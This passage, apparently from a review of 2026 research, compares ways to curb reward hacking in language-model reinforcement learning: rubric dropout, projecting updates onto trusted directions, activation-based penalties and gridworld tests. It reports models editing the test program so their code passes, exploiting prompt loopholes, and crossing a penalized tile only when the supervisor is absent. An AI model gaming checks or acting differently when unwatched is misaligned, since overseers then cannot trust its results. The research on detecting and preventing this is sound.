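The gain also varied with model size and dropout rate. On medical questions, the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained nothing from 50 per cent dropout. The largest model scored half a point lower on medical questions with 60 per cent dropout than with the full rubric, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover what a good answer needs.

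Changing the weights gave worse results than leaving them unchanged. The researchers tried POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the rollouts differ most, and the late medical score fell to 27.0 per cent. They suggest that POW3R may have put more weight on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit. This result supports Verma's doubts about reweighting, though it tests only one rule for choosing the weights.

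Dropout doesn't require a description of the exploit, but it requires a rubric with several reasonably independent criteria. If three criteria reward the same thing, dropping each one independently half the time removes all three in only one step in eight. Yang and colleagues also tested Block Dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording before training and drops each group together. It further improved the stronger judge's scores for every model size in both subjects.

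Neither version should help much when a trick earns undeserved high scores from the judge on most criteria at once, because whichever criteria remain would still reward it. A reward with only one score, such as the one from Lyu and colleagues' accept-or-reject judge, has no criteria to drop.

### Keeping updates in trusted directions

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict how training can change the model, without changing the reward. They first fine-tune the model briefly on clean examples and record how each of its weight matrices changes. They then use singular value decomposition to split each change into separate directions, rank these by size, and keep the largest 1, 5 or 10.

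During reinforcement learning, the program calculates the usual gradient, which is the change that would raise the reward fastest, and keeps only the part that lies along the trusted directions:

new gradient = U × Λ × Uᵀ × gradient

The columns of U are the trusted directions, and Λ gives more weight to those that changed most during the clean training. With one trusted direction, a gradient with a component of 3 along it and 4 perpendicular to it would keep only the component of 3.

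The idea came from comparing a clean run with one in which the model learned a hack. Between steps 20 and 80, the main direction of change stayed more consistent in the clean run, with an average similarity of about 0.8 across most parts of the model, about 0.2 higher than in the hacking run. Hacking accompanied a change of direction, but the comparison doesn't show that the change caused the hacking.

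Deng and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. The table gives the true reward, which they measured without the loophole.

| Method | Best | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0 |
| Penalty on large gradients | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Training that favours flat minima | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0 |
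| 1 trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| 5 trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| 10 trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

(An epoch is one pass through the training problems.)

The other two methods also needed no description of the exploit, but they only delayed the collapse. Projection preserved the true reward throughout the two epochs, though these may have ended too early to show whether the effect would last. If the stated batch size counts rollouts, each epoch took about 95 steps, so the table stops near step 190. The researchers describe the runs with 5 and 10 directions as free of hacking only until step 200. With one direction, the training reward did not reach the level associated with hacking within 400 steps.

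The method requires clean examples that cover what the model should learn. If legitimate improvement needs a change that those examples did not produce, projection will block it. Part of the benefit may come from restricting the update in any way, so a useful control would project onto the same number of random directions. The researchers report no such control and call their study preliminary.

### Reducing reward when a shortcut shows inside the model

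In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) adjust the reward using the model's internal activity. They trained small models on programming problems and allowed them to alter the program that tested their solutions. A solution earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing all the tests.

The models tried to alter the tests from the start, but most attempts failed, and after about ten steps they shifted towards solving the problems. From about step 25, a working version of the exploit became dominant. This happened sooner when the researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. On easier problems, one of the two main models kept solving honestly, but the other, which solved fewer, still returned to hacking. These results agree with the earlier evidence that exploits spread faster when honest success is rare.

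To detect the shortcut, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. One sentence in each pair describes gaming a measure, and the other describes doing the job properly. They averaged the difference in the model's internal activity over 60 pairs to get a "shortcut" direction, and kept the other 20 to check it. A rollout's score is how far the model's activity lies along that direction.

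For a rollout whose score is z standard deviations above its group's average, the better of their two penalties is

new reward = reward × (1 − α × σ(z))

Rollouts at or below the average keep their full reward. The program then calculates advantages as usual. The researchers say they measure activity at the last token of the prompt, but this would give every rollout in a group the same score, so they presumably mean the end of the response.

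At the chosen setting, the method does more than discount reward, although the paper describes it as a discount. The table shows how much of the full 3.5 points remains for a hack one standard deviation above average, and the resulting hacking rates for the model Phi-4-mini.

| Penalty | Reward left for the hack | Hacking rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 99.9% |
| Subtract 2z | 1.5 | 64.8% |
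| Multiply, α = 1 | 0.94 | 84.0% |
| Multiply, α = 2 | −1.62 | 24.9% |

A program with no hack that compiles but fails its tests receives a reward of 0.5. Only the last penalty puts the hack's reward below 0.5, and only that penalty made hacking uncommon. As with ordinary penalties, the effect probably depended on whether the hack still scored higher than the alternatives in its group.

With the same setting, the hacking rate fell from 78.9 to 15.1 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B, and from 75.2 to 16.0 per cent for Qwen3-8B. Phi-4-mini's success on problems where it could not alter the tests rose from 1.2 to 12.0 per cent, close to the 15.2 per cent it reached when it never had the chance to cheat. A simpler penalty gave much of the benefit without examining the model's internal activity. It was based on asking Claude Haiku 4.5 whether a rollout seemed to exploit the tests, and with it Phi-4-mini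 hacked 31.6 per cent of the time.

The formula is also likely to penalize honest solutions, because when α is 2, a correct solution even slightly above average on the shortcut score loses all its reward. But the measured drop was small. In training runs without the loophole, Phi-4-mini's success rate was 15.0 per cent with the penalty and 15.2 per cent without it. The method may also be unable to reverse a hack that has already taken over, because it compares rollouts within a group. If every rollout in the group hacks, those below the group's average shortcut score keep their full reward.

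The method does not require a list of exploits, but its users must choose what kind of behaviour to look for. Wu and Tang also tested directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated, and chose the shortcut direction because it tracked hacking most closely in this setting. A different exploit might need another direction. The shortcut direction hardly changed during ordinary training, but training against the score favours hacks that don't raise it. They also acknowledge that preventing a model from editing its tests would usually be simpler in practice.

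### When the reward itself favours the exploit

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested several changes to how the policy explores or learns, leaving the reward itself unchanged. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid tasks from 2017, into text. Each task has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers want.

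In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track, but it can also earn reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow. In Absent Supervisor, a shorter path crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. Before training, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters scored poorly on both the observed and the hidden reward. Training created a gap between the two rewards. In Boat Race, the two largest models reached an observed reward of about 22 but a hidden reward near 0. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25.

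Çağatan and Zhao then tried four remedies, though not all of them on both tasks:

- Finer credit assignment compared individual actions taken from the same position, instead of giving a whole rollout one advantage. It led to the same behaviour.
- Prompts asked the model to consider unexplored areas and question the obvious move. These delayed the unsafe path in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it.
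- A longer history showed the model its last ten steps instead of two, so that it could notice repetition. This made no difference.
- An entropy bonus rewarded the policy for keeping its choices varied. A small bonus changed nothing, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent.

The researchers conclude that the models settled on the first rewarding behaviour they found and never sampled the safe one. The small group size of four rollouts per prompt may have contributed. A behaviour that appeared in 1 per cent of rollouts would be present in about 4 per cent of groups of four and 15 per cent of groups of sixteen.

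But sampling the safe behaviour might not have been enough for the agents to learn it. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps of Boat Race without any training on it. Its hidden reward was 48.4, but its observed reward was only 24.1, barely more than the trained agents earned by stepping back and forth. This small difference would have given GRPO little basis for favouring laps. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more observed reward whenever the supervisor is away, so better exploration could strengthen the unsafe behaviour.

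Training worked better on Distributional Shift, where the observed reward was also the intended one. The agents improved steadily, and the gains carried over to the validation episodes. But a matching reward was not always enough. In Island Navigation, the smaller models learned to walk into water because this ended the episode quickly and avoided the penalty for each further step. This was a failure of exploration, since reaching the goal would have earned far more reward, and one of the 14-billion-parameter runs did learn to reach it.

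The methods that need no description of the exploit would also need extra information in Boat Race. Rubric Dropout would need several criteria to drop from, but Boat Race has only a single reward. Projection would need clean examples of completed laps, and Advantage Modification would need an internal signal that distinguishes completing laps from stepping back and forth.
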